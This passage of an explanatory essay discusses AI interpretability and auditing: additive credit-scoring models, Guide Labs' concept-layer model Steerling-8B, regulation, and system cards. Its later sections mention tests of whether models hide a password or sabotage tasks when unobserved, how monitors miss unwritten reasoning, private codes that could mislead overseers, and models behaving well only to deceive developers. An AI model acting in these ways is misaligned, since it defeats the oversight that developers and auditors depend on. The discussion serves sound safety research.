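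An additive model also requires far fewer direct queries. The bank can change one feature at a time and add up the effects, so it needs only 101 runs instead of the 26 billion required to test every combination of eleven values for ten features.

However, the model can no longer represent interactions. For the bank's model, which scores applicants on a permanent job and savings, the closest additive model is the explanation that Zhang and colleagues call truthful. It explains the bank's model only approximately, because it gets every score wrong by five points. If the bank adopts it as the new scoring model, it becomes an exact explanation of the scores that applicants receive. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much the five points matter to the bank's lending.

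Language models cannot be additive in their words, because a word like "not" changes the meaning of whatever follows it. Guide Labs, an AI company, instead made a later stage of the computation additive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The researchers first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a program that used them to label more than a trillion words and word pieces. They then trained the model to recognise these concepts and put an additive layer between the main network and the output.

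The score for each possible next word is therefore exactly the sum of contributions from labelled concepts and from a part that the labels do not capture. Suppose the word "aspirin" scores 6, with 4 from the concept of medicine and 2 from the unlabelled part. Removing the concept reduces the score to 2. Users can change the model's behaviour this way without retraining it.

Steerling-8B's training also provides a natural baseline for an absent word, which is a hidden word. The model learns by filling in hidden words, so it often sees inputs with words missing. SHAP, by contrast, may have to run a loan model on applicants who could not exist.

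On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models. Those models had used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. Better evidence comes from training smaller models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues found that the layer caused a small disadvantage that stayed the same as the models grew, while their measures of interpretability improved. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models.

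These results come from the company that makes the model, which also designed some of the measures. The layer explains only the last stage. It shows that the concept of medicine raised the score for "aspirin", but not why the concept became active, which depends on the main network, an ordinary transformer. The contributions add up exactly, which is a form of completeness, but an overseer can be sure what they mean only if the labels are accurate and the unlabelled part is small. The approach leaves less to explain afterwards, but for what remains the overseer still needs the methods whose weaknesses Palumbo and colleagues and Mahale describe.

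### Who can impose a restriction

An auditor who must choose a method before seeing the models, or a standards body that writes one procedure for every company, is in the same position as Arrow's designers, who choose a voting rule before they know what people will want. If the procedure must work for any neural network, the results about rich classes of models apply to it in full.

Unlike an election official, who must take voters' preferences as given, a developer can choose what kind of model to train. A bank that builds its own scoring model can make it additive, and a company that trains a language model can include a concept layer from the start. A business that rents access to someone else's language model does not have this choice, even if the law makes that business responsible for explaining decisions.

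Regulators could narrow the domain by law, for instance by allowing only additive models in credit scoring, where there are few features and each applicant may want an explanation. Requiring concept layers in the most capable language models would be a much bigger step. The drawbacks of these layers have been measured only in models with at most eight billion parameters, where they were small. Expecting them to stay small in the largest models is an extrapolation.

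The auditor also has to be able to check whether a model meets the restriction. A few runs may be enough to disprove a false claim that a model is additive. In the bank's original model, a permanent job adds 10 points for an applicant without savings and 30 for one with them, so four runs prove that the model is not additive. Passing many such tests does not prove that a model is additive, but the auditor can determine whether it is by inspecting its structure. Steerling-8B's structure likewise guarantees that the contributions add up, but not that a concept labelled "medicine" responds only to medicine. The auditor would have to test that on a great deal of text.

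### What developers rely on in practice

Developers of the most capable language models mostly train them first and study them afterwards. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2026, these cards included evidence from inside the models, but the overall judgments were based largely on behaviour.

The AI company Anthropic published a card for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with a section on the model's internals that included large-scale monitoring of the network's activity during training. The card also reports many tests of behaviour, such as whether the model could hide a password or sabotage a task only when it would attract little attention. In June, Anthropic opened its summary of the alignment assessment for Claude Mythos 5 with the model's behaviour in tests, which was roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus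 4.8.

Part of the reason is that internal evidence is hard to read. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the output of earlier tools still required careful interpretation by trained researchers. The new method describes the network's activity in ordinary sentences. For example, when the model had to finish a rhyming couplet, the sentences indicated that it had chosen "rabbit" before writing the line.

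One part of the system translates activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. These parts correspond to the translations α and γ in the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues, and they have the same weakness. Because the two parts learn together, they could in principle develop a private code, in which a sentence allows accurate reconstruction but doesn't mean what a human reader thinks it means. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the sentences are true, and an auditor would have to confirm important ones another way, such as by changing the activity and observing what the model does.

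Evidence from behaviour is also incomplete. Developers often monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that this misses any unwritten reasoning. It adds that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Two explanation methods that always agree may do so for the same reason.

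In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review research on mechanistic interpretability. They argue that the main reason to look inside a model is that behavioural tests are unreliable if the model behaves well only to deceive its developers. But they find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such cases.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity tests.
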